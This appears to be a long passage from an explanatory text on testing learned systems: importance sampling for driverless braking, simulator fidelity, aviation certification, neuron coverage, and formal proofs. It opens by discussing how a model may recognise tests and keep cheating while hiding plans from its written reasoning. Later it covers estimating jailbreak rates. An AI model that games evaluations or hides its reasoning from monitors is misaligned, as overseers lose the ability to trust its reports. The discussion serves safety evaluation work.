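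Even a fully independent tester can't stop a model from recognising a test. Monitoring the model in ordinary use avoids this problem, and METR credits OpenAI with doing so extensively inside the company. METR also approves of OpenAI's decision not to train on the model's written reasoning. If developers penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat, the model might stop cheating, or it might keep cheating without writing the plan down. Its reasoning would then be a poor way to tell which had happened. METR adds that outsiders can't settle this in an ordinary pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

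## Whether simulation and targeted search can supply the rare cases

Collecting 30,000 new encounters on real roads for every release of the braking function would be slow, but a simulator could produce them overnight. It could also make a dangerous situation thousands of times more common than it is in real traffic. If the testers know the ratio, they can correct for it and still estimate how often the function would fail in use.

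### Twenty failures in 100,000 runs

Suppose a child runs out from behind a van in 1 of every 10 million encounters, and the braking function fails to stop the vehicle in 2 percent of those cases. These cases add 2 failures per billion encounters. Testers who sampled encounters as often as they occur in real use would need about 500 million runs, on average, to see one such failure.

Importance sampling means running rare situations more often than they occur and weighting the results to correct for it. If the testers stage the child in 1 of every 100 runs, she will appear about 1,000 times in 100,000 runs, and the function will fail about 20 times. The child is now 100,000 times as common as on real streets, so each failure counts as only 1/100,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is

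20 × (1/100,000) / 100,000 = 2 in a billion.

With 20 failures, the margin of error is about 44 percent either way. Plain trials would need about 10 billion runs to reach the same margin.

The testers have to supply the figure of 1 in 10 million themselves. If children really run out in 1 of every million encounters, each failure should count ten times as much, and the true failure rate is 2 in 100 million. More simulated runs wouldn't reveal the error, because the assumed frequency affects only the weights given to the runs. Somebody has to measure the frequency on real streets. This is easier than measuring failures, because any car with a camera can record children running out, whoever is driving.

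The testers also learn almost nothing from the estimate about failures in other situations. The other 99,000 runs are ordinary encounters, each with a weight close to 1. Suppose the function also fails in some unsuspected situation that comes up once in a million encounters. There is a 91 percent chance that it never appears in those runs. The testers would then report a failure rate of 2 in a billion when the true rate is about 500 times higher.

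### Learning from weaker versions of the system

Testers who don't already know which situations are dangerous have to find them. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did this using records of the system's own training. They tested two kinds of simulated agents. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall, and the other kept a humanoid body standing and failed if the body fell.

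A typical fully trained humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Even 300,000 random tests, roughly as many episodes as the agent had trained for, would have a 7 percent chance of showing no falls. But agents fall much more often early in training, so the researchers used records of training episodes to train a neural network to predict failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To search for a failure in the fully trained agent, they drew a batch of ordinary starting conditions, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

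They also used the predictions to estimate failure rates through importance sampling. They chose each starting condition with probability proportional to the square root of its predicted risk, which minimises the random error in the estimate if the predictions are right. A condition with 400 times the predicted risk of another is therefore only 20 times as likely to be run.

| Episodes needed | Car | Humanoid |
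|---|---|---|
| To find one failure at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate at random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The predictor made searching for failures about 198 times faster for the car and 3,100 times faster for the humanoid, but it made estimating the failure rate only 14 times faster for the car and 34 times for the humanoid. A search can stop at the first failure of any kind, whereas an estimate of the rate has to include every kind in the right proportion. The search figures are medians over five agents, and the rate estimates had to be within a factor of three of the truth 95 percent of the time.

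A search, like debug testing, gives no failure rate, even when it finds no failures. An agent that survives 10,000 conditions picked by the predictor may still fail in more than 3 of every 10,000 episodes, because the predictor may have missed the conditions that cause failures. The staged encounters with the child can put a limit on the failure rate, but only because the testers drew them at random from a situation whose frequency they knew. If the braking function stopped in all 1,000 of them, the testers could claim that it fails in fewer than 3 of every 1,000 such encounters, and therefore that this situation causes fewer than 3 failures in every 10 billion encounters overall.

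Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the situations in which agents had failed during training. One humanoid agent did not fail in any of these reruns, but it still fell in other situations. It may have learned to handle those cases without overcoming the underlying weakness.

The predictor depends on the finished agent failing in ways related to how its weaker versions failed. A braking function might acquire a new fault late in training, for example by learning to ignore shadows and therefore also people in dark clothes. The researchers acknowledge that their method is insufficient if the new failures look nothing like the earlier ones, and that it will often underestimate the failure rate if the predictor underrates the chance of failure in some conditions. They suggest running random tests alongside it, which at most doubles the amount of testing. They could check their estimates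 against 5 million random episodes for the car and 20 million for the humanoid, but no one could run enough episodes to check a failure rate of one in a billion.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Danger in traffic depends on what other drivers do from moment to moment, so a starting condition doesn't determine what happens. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues therefore trained the simulated traffic. The surrounding cars mostly behave as people do in recordings of real driving, but at selected moments a neural network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in.

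The weight of a whole run is the product of P/q over all its moments, where P is the natural probability of what the other drivers do at a given moment and q is its probability in the test. Suppose the natural probability that a driver cuts in at some moment is 1 in 10,000, and the network raises it to 1 in 10. A crash after that move counts as 1/1,000 of a crash, and one that took two such moves counts as 1/1,000,000.

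This network is hard to train because nearly all moments of driving contain no information about crashes. The researchers discarded the non-critical moments, which made up 99.3 percent of the data in one experiment, and trained the network on the rest.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the car under test crashed in ordinary traffic in about 1 of every 6 million runs of 400 metres. Measuring that rate to within 30 percent would take 190 million ordinary runs. With the trained traffic, it took an average of 91,000, or about 2,100 times fewer. The trained traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often, so the number of runs needed fell by a much smaller factor than the crash rate rose. By these figures, the 190 million ordinary runs would contain about 30 crashes and the 91,000 runs about 290. More crashes are needed when their weights are very unequal, because a few heavily weighted ones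 can dominate the average.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that producing more failures doesn't by itself improve an estimate. For example, in one variant in Feng and colleagues' study, the network produced more and more crashes as it trained, but the weighted estimate of the crash rate came out too low. The researchers found the error because they had also run 234 million episodes in ordinary simulated traffic.

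The researchers then tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on empty tracks while a computer added virtual traffic around it. They reached the same 30 percent margin after 156 runs on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. Ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million runs on each. This setup includes real brakes and tyres, but the other drivers are still simulated.

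### A small margin of error around the wrong answer

In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove that importance sampling can badly underestimate the probability of a rare event and still pass the usual accuracy check. Their proof uses a failure region with two separate parts, one of which the testers have missed.

Suppose temperatures follow a normal distribution, and a camera fails when the temperature is more than 4 standard deviations above average or more than 3 below. The testers know only about the failures in heat, so they centre their simulated temperatures 4 standard deviations above average. In 10,000 runs, the camera fails about half the time. After weighting the results to correct for this shift, they estimate 3.2 failures per 100,000, with a margin of error of about 4 percent.

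The true rate is 138 per 100,000, because failures in the cold are far more common. But a run in this test has only about a 1 in a trillion chance of being cold enough, so the testers will never see one. They calculate the margin of error from how much their weighted results vary, so it doesn't reflect failures that never occurred in the test. They would have done better with 10,000 ordinary runs, which would have included about 14 failures.

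Automatic methods that search for the dangerous regions can make the same mistake if they find one region and miss another. Arief and colleagues propose drawing a generous boundary around the failures found so far and estimating the probability of everything inside it. If the boundary encloses all the failures, the result is an upper limit rather than an underestimate. Their proof that it encloses them all assumes, roughly, that making a failing condition more extreme in a chosen direction never makes it safe. The camera doesn't satisfy this assumption, since warming it up after it fails in the cold makes it work again. Testers also have to know how often each input occurs, as they did for the child behind the van.

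### A crash rate for Autoware

The Michigan group that trained the traffic has since proposed a programme of independent testing that uses it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage test. The first stage resembles a driving exam, with cases chosen to cover different levels of difficulty. The second puts the car in simulated traffic that sometimes behaves dangerously, and uses importance sampling to estimate the car's crash rate.

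*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills in the exam and collided in 79 percent of cases in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. Those cases were deliberately hard, so 79 percent isn't its failure rate in use. Over about 3,500 simulated laps of a small urban circuit, its estimated crash rate was 3 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The 2025 version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, already mentions the same number of laps, so the crash rate probably describes fairly old software.

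The gap is so large that a moderately wrong simulator wouldn't change the conclusion. Even if the simulator made Autoware look ten times as dangerous as it is, Autoware would still crash 100 times as often as people. The same test would be much weaker evidence for a car that appeared 20 percent safer than people, because a small error in the simulator could account for the whole advantage.

The test also found faults that its designers hadn't anticipated. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular position relative to the car, Autoware tried to plan a new path and got stuck. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. Nobody had scripted the exact positions that triggered it, which is a good argument for using simulated traffic over a fixed list of scenarios.

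But the simulation chooses dangerous moves by estimating how likely they would be to make a human-like driver crash. If Autoware has trouble with something that people find easy, the simulation won't stage it more often than usual. The correct weights still make the estimate unbiased, so the average over endless repetitions of the test would be right. However, a test of limited length could still miss a rare fault almost every time it is run.

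Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla running FSD version 12.5.5 on a real track, where it avoided a dummy car and a dummy child in all ten cases. Even if they had drawn those cases at random, ten passes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 percent. Track tests like these are useful for checking a simulator, but they are too slow to replace one.

### Rare behaviour in language models

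A developer may test a language model on a few thousand queries before users send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) looked for warning signs in tests where nothing had gone wrong. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query, sent 10,000 times, might produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. Researchers can calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer without waiting for it to appear, because the model assigns a probability to each possible next word.

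The more queries people send, the more dangerous the worst of them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues assume that Q(n), the probability of harm for roughly the worst of n queries, follows

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k).

The constants C and k are fitted to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these chances have exponents of −6 and −4, so multiplying the number of queries by ten moves the exponent a third of the way to zero. If that pattern continues, the exponent will be about −2.7 at 10,000 queries and −1.8 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

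The researchers tried this with requests for help making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50). If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten (a factor of about 3,000). The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

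A developer could use forecasts like these to see that a model may still fail in use after a test with no failures, but the forecasts are too rough to establish a low failure rate. They also assume that the queries in the test and in use come from the same source. A language model wrote all the queries in this experiment, whereas people who want to misuse a model can learn from each other's successes.

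Subset simulation takes a different approach, breaking a very rare event into a chain of more common ones. To estimate a probability of 1 in 100,000, testers could run 20,000 random cases, rank them by how close they came to failure and keep the closest tenth. They would then generate 20,000 variations that come at least that close, keep the closest tenth of those, and continue until they reach actual failures. Five steps of one tenth each give

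0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000.

This takes about 100,000 runs, whereas plain trials would need about 10 million for an error of 10 percent. The testers need a way to score how close a run came to failure. For a car, they might use the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian, but it is much less obvious how to score how close a chatbot came to giving a harmful answer.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns the score from labelled examples of failures and normal cases. The paper applies this method to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, using the internal activity of Llama Guard, a model that screens text for safety. It assumes a large population of users, a small share of whom are hostile. When at least 1 user in 1,000 was hostile, the estimated probability of a jailbreak differed from a reference figure by an average of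 2.6 percent. But the reference figures had an average margin of error of 27.9 percent, so the method's true error could be much larger than 2.6 percent.

To estimate the probability of a jailbreak, testers have to assume what share of users are hostile. If the real share is twice what they assume, the true probability will be roughly twice their estimate. They also need labelled failures to correct for the score's errors. If 90 percent of the cases the score flags are real jailbreaks, and it flags 60 percent of all known jailbreaks, they multiply the flagged share by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. This correction can't account for a kind of jailbreak that nobody has labelled.

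Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how far their estimate is likely to rise above the true probability of failure, under certain assumptions. This would help show that a system fails too often, but a safety argument needs a limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true probability, which the proof doesn't give.

### How closely a simulator matches the road

Every estimate from a simulator is about the simulated world. Liu and colleagues identify two main sources of error in their simulator: the information that reaches the car's sensors and the behaviour of simulated people. They avoided the first by giving Autoware the correct positions of all nearby objects. Their crash rate therefore excludes crashes caused by the car failing to detect someone, and the risk of such crashes is the main thing to know about a learned braking function.

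To check the second, they compared the simulated human drivers with real ones. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, and the mix of crash types was also similar. Liu and colleagues tune the simulator to produce this close agreement, as they explain in the first part of the study. The simulated drivers cause crashes by occasionally ignoring a nearby vehicle. The researchers compare these crashes with real records, adjust the probability of each type of human error by up to a factor of two, and repeat until the simulated crashes match the records.

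Tuning is sensible, since a simulator with too few crashes would be useless. But matching the crash records used for tuning is like scoring well on training data. Correctly predicting the crashes in a city whose records weren't used would be stronger evidence. Even then, simulated drivers could crash as often as real ones but for different reasons. If real drivers often skid and simulated ones only fail to look, a driverless car that copes badly with skidding traffic will seem safer than it is.

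A more direct check is to stage the same encounter in the simulator and on a test track, then compare measurements such as the stopping distance. This takes far fewer runs than counting crashes. Suppose the simulator gives wet roads a friction coefficient of 0.7 when the real figure is 0.4. From 50 km/h, the simulated car can stop in about 14 metres and the real one in about 25. A few measured stops on a wet track would expose the error.

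If nobody makes those measurements, using the same simulator for training and testing will hide the error. Training penalises needless braking, so the highest-scoring function may be one that brakes only once a person is 16 metres away. It would pass every simulated test, because the test roads have the same extra grip, but on a real wet road it would hit the person at about 30 km/h. Running more simulated trials would make the makers more confident without revealing the error.

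The problem is worse than an ordinary measurement error because training tends to select behaviour that benefits from the simulator's errors. Something similar happened in Tartu, where policies exploited their scoring rule at traffic lights. Engineers who designed the braking function from published friction measurements could also get a number wrong, but they would have no systematic tendency to repeat the simulator's errors. If their number differed from the simulator's, somebody would have a reason to investigate.

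Makers can reduce the risk by testing in a simulator that another team built. The self-play policy's score dropped sharply when Distelzweig and colleagues put it among unfamiliar traffic, which suggests that even changing the other drivers can expose weaknesses. But two simulators may rely on the same recordings or the same textbook value for friction and so make the same errors. Some of the checks therefore have to come from real roads.

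### Situations that nobody modelled

A simulator can combine familiar things in ways nobody thought of, as it did at the roundabout, but it can't include anything people left out, as with the simulated missile attacks. If the simulated streets never contain a person lying on the road, no weighting can produce that situation.

The simulation in Feng and colleagues' study varied how vehicles moved and the shape of the road. It left out weather and other conditions, which the researchers say they could add with enough data. They proved that their estimate is unbiased, meaning that it matches what ordinary trials in the same simulated traffic would give. The proof doesn't show that the simulated traffic includes everything a car will meet.

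As in plain trials, leaving out even a rare situation can hide a much higher failure rate, and better sampling in the simulator would not reveal it. Real driving can help measure what is missing if engineers count the encounters that the simulator couldn't have produced, rather than crashes. If they find none in 3 million representative encounters, they can say with 95 percent confidence that such encounters are fewer than 1 in a million. Good–Turing estimation can also estimate the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind. If 50 of a million encounters belong to kinds that have each appeared exactly once, that chance is about 50 in a million.

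Looking for unfamiliar encounters is much quicker than waiting for deaths, and engineers can do it while people are driving. But they need a way to recognise these encounters, which is hard if the recording software also fails to detect the person on the road. They also can't assume that the function would handle unfamiliar encounters well. If it might fail in all of them, engineers would need at least 1.5 billion real encounters, none of them unfamiliar, to support an overall failure rate as low as 2 in a billion.

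## Whether requirements can be written and checked for a learned system

People who rely on the design process would rather check the braking function against requirements than count encounters. They can do that only if somebody can write requirements for a learned function and check them without counting encounters.

### From a collision to five pixels

The University of York's AMLAS method shows how far engineers can get in writing and checking requirements for a learned system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method, and one of its examples is a car that has to detect pedestrians at a crossing.

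The engineers start from a hazard, such as the car hitting someone on the crossing, and work out how the learned component could contribute to it. They then write a requirement in ordinary words: when the car is 50 metres away, the component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. These steps are the same whether the component is learned or designed.

They then translate the requirement into things they can measure in the network's output. The network marks a pedestrian by drawing a box in the image, and the box may be at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest one that would hold the whole person. The network must place the person within 5 pixels of the true position, and it must recognise that somebody is there with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must do this in all the lighting the car will meet and whatever the person's pose. (A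 requirement about pose might at least make somebody think of a person lying on the road.)

The figures are illustrations, but they show how much can go wrong in the translation. A network that never draws a box satisfies the 10 percent rule. If 93 percent of the test images contain nobody, a network that always answers "nobody" has an accuracy of 0.93. If 0.93 instead means the share of people detected, the network may miss 7 of every 100 people in a single frame. Those misses could be harmless if a later frame catches the person, since a car at 50 km/h takes 3.6 seconds to cover 50 metres and a camera taking ten frames a second gets 36 chances in that time. But a network that misses someone because of a dark coat will probably miss them in most of the 36 frames. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask engineers to validate the translated requirements by expert review or by simulating a system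 that meets them and checking whether it is safe.

Since nobody writes the parameters, the next requirements apply to the data. The images must come from a camera mounted roughly where the car's camera will be, and they must cover sunlight, cloud, headlights and street lighting. The labels must follow a stated rule, such as marking the part of the pedestrian nearest the road. The proportions of different groups in the data also matter. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for detecting kidney failure that was trained on data in which 93.6 percent came from men, although doctors would use it for women as well. A separate team then collects realistic but difficult images, hides them from the developers, and runs at least one check for every requirement.

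This restores several links that the learned braking function lacked. An engineer can trace the hazard to a measurable requirement, a data requirement, the images and a test, but still not to the parameters. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that good data can't guarantee that the model will meet its requirements. They also say it is very hard to write a credible set of concrete requirements for an open setting, let alone a complete one.

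The final check also uses a sample, so its result has the usual margin of error. The network would have to score about 94.4 percent on 10,000 new images for its makers to claim 93 percent accuracy.

### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators require strict checks of software against its requirements. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, accepts that a learned system's behaviour may be hard to describe fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones, so it also asks for "learning assurance". Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, explain this in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Applicants must give adequate confidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the result meets its requirements and copes with new or disturbed inputs. The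 process turns the V model into a W by adding a second V for data, training and checks on the trained model.

EASA also wants applicants to quantify how well a model will generalise to new inputs. In principle, they could do this from the training data alone, using the margin given earlier for the best of k programs, where k is the number of networks that training could have produced. A small network with 13,000 parameters of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 416,000 possible settings, so a margin of one percentage point would require about 1.4 billion independent training examples. Sharper bounds exist, but developers of large networks usually estimate generalisation by testing on held-out data, which is a form of sampling.

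For now, EASA won't accept learned components at levels A and B, the two strictest. It also limits approval to supervised learning (training on labelled examples) that finishes before the system goes into service. This excludes reinforcement learning, though EASA (2026) addressed it in draft guidance released in June. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet answered comments on its first proposed AI rules, whose comment period closed in March.

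The international standard intended to do for learned systems what DO-178C does for designed ones has similar limits. The American body SAE and the European body EUROCAE are writing it together, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. According to their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only supervised models that stop learning before use, up to level C. It therefore won't help an engineer certify a flight control trained by trial and error. SAE's first ballot on the draft produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, and a report on reinforcement learning as due six months later.

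Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA, the American regulator, thinks the draft emphasises the development process over evaluating the finished system. Supporters of trials would recognise this complaint. The FAA wants applicants to measure properties of the trained model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly.

The FAA has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for one neural network, which recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is a level D function, and pilots can ignore its recommendations. It replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so testers can presumably use that algorithm to get the right answer for any input they choose, which they could not do for a network that interprets pictures of streets.

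### Counting neurons

Processing a single image runs nearly all of a neural network's code, so researchers have tried counting neurons instead of lines. A neuron is a small calculation inside the network. In a common design, it multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative.

Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017). For a set of tests T and a threshold t, it is

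(number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test in T) / (number of neurons).

If the tests push 600 of a network's 1,000 neurons above the threshold at least once, coverage is 60 percent. Testers hope the other 400 will indicate where to look next, as unexecuted lines of code do.

The comparison with lines of code is weak, because a line usually does one thing while a neuron contributes to many answers. In the classifier that relied on snow to recognise bears, pictures of bears in snow and dogs on grass might activate every neuron, including those that respond to snow or to a dog's ears. Coverage would be 100 percent even though the testers had never tried a dog in snow.

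Experimental evidence is mostly against neuron coverage. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Zenan Li and colleagues found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of natural inputs in it that the network got wrong. They think that earlier studies, which had seemed to show that raising coverage exposed faults, probably found those faults because their test generators also altered images to fool the network.

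Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They took existing methods for generating images that fool a network and added a term that rewarded higher coverage. Increasing coverage produced tests that exposed fewer defects, looked less natural, and pushed the network towards a narrower range of answers.

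The errors in that study were deliberately induced, so coverage might still help with other kinds. Researchers have proposed stricter versions, including one modelled on the Level A rule that each condition must change a decision by itself. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, accepts that such measures can hint at systematic errors but says they don't address whether the results are valid. That seems about right, so a tester with spare time could look at the neurons that never activated but shouldn't put the coverage percentage in a safety case.

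### Counting situations

Testers can also check which operating conditions they have covered without looking inside the network. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at 7 times of day, in 7 kinds of weather and at 8 levels of obstruction, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might reveal that there are no pictures of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning.

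This is more useful than neuron coverage because people can understand the gaps and fill them. But one picture of each combination is little evidence of how the system performs on it. Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in every combination would take 3,000 pictures of each without a failure, or about 51 million in total. A list of conditions for driving through a city would be far longer. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) say in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that PAS 8800, a recent safety standard for AI in road vehicles, states what developers must achieve but leaves open how they can verify it.

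Covering every combination equally also gives the wrong average, since some are much more common than others. Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to the list of conditions, which turns it into a detailed operational profile. Ten conditions with seven values each have 282 million combinations, too many for anyone to estimate a probability for each. Wiesbrock therefore asks experts only for the frequency of each value by itself, which takes 70 numbers, and for simple rules about how conditions depend on each other, such as snow being more likely in winter. Algorithms then calculate the probabilities of the combinations. Testers can draw representative cases from the finished model and calculate how many they need for a given quality target. He demonstrates the modelling on obstacle detection for automatic trains.

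The rules about dependence matter a great deal. In the small profile used earlier for the braking function, 30 percent of encounters happen in rain and 40 percent at night. Those two figures alone are consistent with any share of rainy nights from zero to 30 percent. If r is that share, the invented failure rates give an overall rate of

1.7 + 17r per 100,000 encounters,

which runs from 1.7 to 6.8. The earlier answer of 3.4 depended on knowing that r was 10 percent. An expert who knows how often it rains and how often people drive at night could still be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

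A model of this kind defines "representative test" exactly, and it lets a customer and a developer argue about the numbers before testing starts. Testing still requires sampling. Like a simulator, the model contains only the conditions somebody listed.

### A proof about 300 neurons

For some networks, engineers can check a requirement on every possible input without running any tests. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had stored the advice for different encounters in a table of about two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two speeds. It then scores five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The system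 gives the advice with the lowest score.

Guy Katz and colleagues checked these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). One property they checked is that the network must not choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and coming towards this one. They defined that situation with numerical ranges, including a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and speeds of at least 960 feet per second. Their solver searches for any input within those ranges that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score, and it proves the property if it shows that no such input exists.

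A tiny network shows how a solver can do this for infinitely many inputs. Suppose x and y can each be anything from 0 to 1, and the network computes

max(0, x + y) − max(0, x − y).

The requirement is that the result is never negative. A quick estimate bounds each neuron separately. The left one is at least 0 and the right one is at most 1, so the result is at least −1, which doesn't prove the requirement. The solver then splits the problem according to whether the right neuron is on. If x is greater than y, it is on, and the result is (x + y) − (x − y) = 2y. Otherwise it is off, and the result is x + y. Neither can be negative, so the requirement holds for every input. A million tests without a violation would not have ruled out a violation at an untested input.

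300 neurons can be switched on and off in up to 2^300 combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex avoids checking most of these combinations by treating a neuron's on and off cases separately only when it has to. It proved the head-on property for all 42 networks the researchers tried and found counterexamples to some other properties.

This proof is the closest anyone has come to verifying a learned system like designed software, and it doesn't require knowing what any of the parameters mean. But the property it proves is narrow. At those speeds, the two aircraft would meet in less than a second, so the proof rules out an absurd answer but doesn't show that the network would have given good advice in time. It also assumes that the sensors supply the five inputs correctly.

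In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined whether aircraft following the networks' advice would avoid each other. They traced encounters from moment to moment, assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance and an intruder that flies straight. Even under these favourable assumptions, they found encounters that ended in a collision. Researchers had spent years proving properties of these networks. Their proofs were sound, but most of the properties concerned a single piece of advice rather than the resulting flight, so this was another case of verifying the wrong requirement.

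(Proofs about networks usually have a smaller gap too. They treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, and in 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors to construct failures in networks that a verifier had declared robust.)

Researchers have since applied solvers to much larger networks. One benchmark in the 2022 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition used an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Tools settled some of the questions about the classifier, but each question concerned only one photograph and small changes to its pixels, whereas the ACAS Xu property covers every head-on encounter in a range that people care about.

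What a tool can prove therefore depends more on whether anyone can describe the inputs of interest in numbers than on how many parameters the model has. Hawkins and colleagues note that engineers who can prove a classifier's answer won't change as long as every pixel changes by less than 0.06 still know very little about how it will perform in the rain. Rain changes many pixels by large amounts in a pattern nobody has written down. For the same reason, no solver can check that the braking function stops for every person.

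### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes extending proof from single networks to whole AI systems. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the modelled world. The proof might instead show only that the probability of harm is below some limit.

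This would deal with the problem Bak and Tran found, because the requirement could be "the aircraft do not collide" instead of a rule about one piece of advice. But the world model may be inaccurate. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things, and that nobody has models or measurements good enough to support strong guarantees about the messier parts of the world. If the model overstates the grip of wet roads, as the simulator did in the earlier example, engineers can prove that the modelled car always stops in time, but the real car can still hit people.

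Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as good as the model, but don't think the model has to be complete or exact. It can include uncertainty, so that the proof covers a range of possible worlds. People can inspect the model and test its predictions separately from the AI system. A monitor can also compare those predictions with what happens in use, and switch the system to a safe mode when they diverge.

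This works well for friction. Engineers could prove that the car stops for any coefficient from 0.3 to 0.8. From 50 km/h, it would have to start braking about 33 metres away, even on dry roads where a coefficient of 0.7 would allow 14. The coefficient on ice can fall below 0.3, but the car can measure wheel slip and slow down. Anyone can also read and test the assumption.

This answer is much weaker for the camera. To prove that the car stops for people, the world model would have to describe every way a person can appear in an image, and nobody has managed to write such a description. Engineers could learn the model from data instead, but then they would have to test it on samples to find out how often it was wrong. A monitor can't detect that a prediction has failed if the camera never registered the person.

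### Splitting off the part that can be proved

The makers of the braking function could still use proof for part of it. They could divide it into two networks, one that locates people in the camera image and a much smaller one that decides whether to brake. The smaller network would receive the distance, the closing speed and a signal that the sensors are working, and would be comparable to the networks in ACAS Xu. Even if it learned all its behaviour by trial and error, a solver could check that it commands full braking whenever the time to impact is below two seconds, for every distance and speed in the permitted range. If the makers retrained the network, they could run the solver again overnight.

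Engineers would have to estimate from samples how often the larger network finds people, which is difficult because of rare cases, reused tests and unfamiliar streets. Dividing the function also has a drawback. Developers who train one network from camera to brake do so partly because it can use hints that no distance measurement contains, such as a child looking at a ball across the road.

Language models allow a similar division. Suppose a bank lets a model answer customers and make payments of up to 500 euros. A few lines of designed code between the model and the payment system can block larger payments, whatever the model writes, and engineers can verify those lines without knowing anything about the model. If the model writes a program to a precise specification, engineers may be able to prove that the program meets it without considering how the model produced it.

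But the bank also needs the model not to mislead customers. Nobody has a definition of "mislead" that a solver could use, and whether an answer misleads depends on what the customer already believes. The bank can't test every possible message either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10^470 messages of 100 fragments. It can write the requirement in plain language and give it to reviewers, who will disagree about some answers. To estimate how often the model breaks the requirement, the reviewers have to read a sample of conversations and count the violations.
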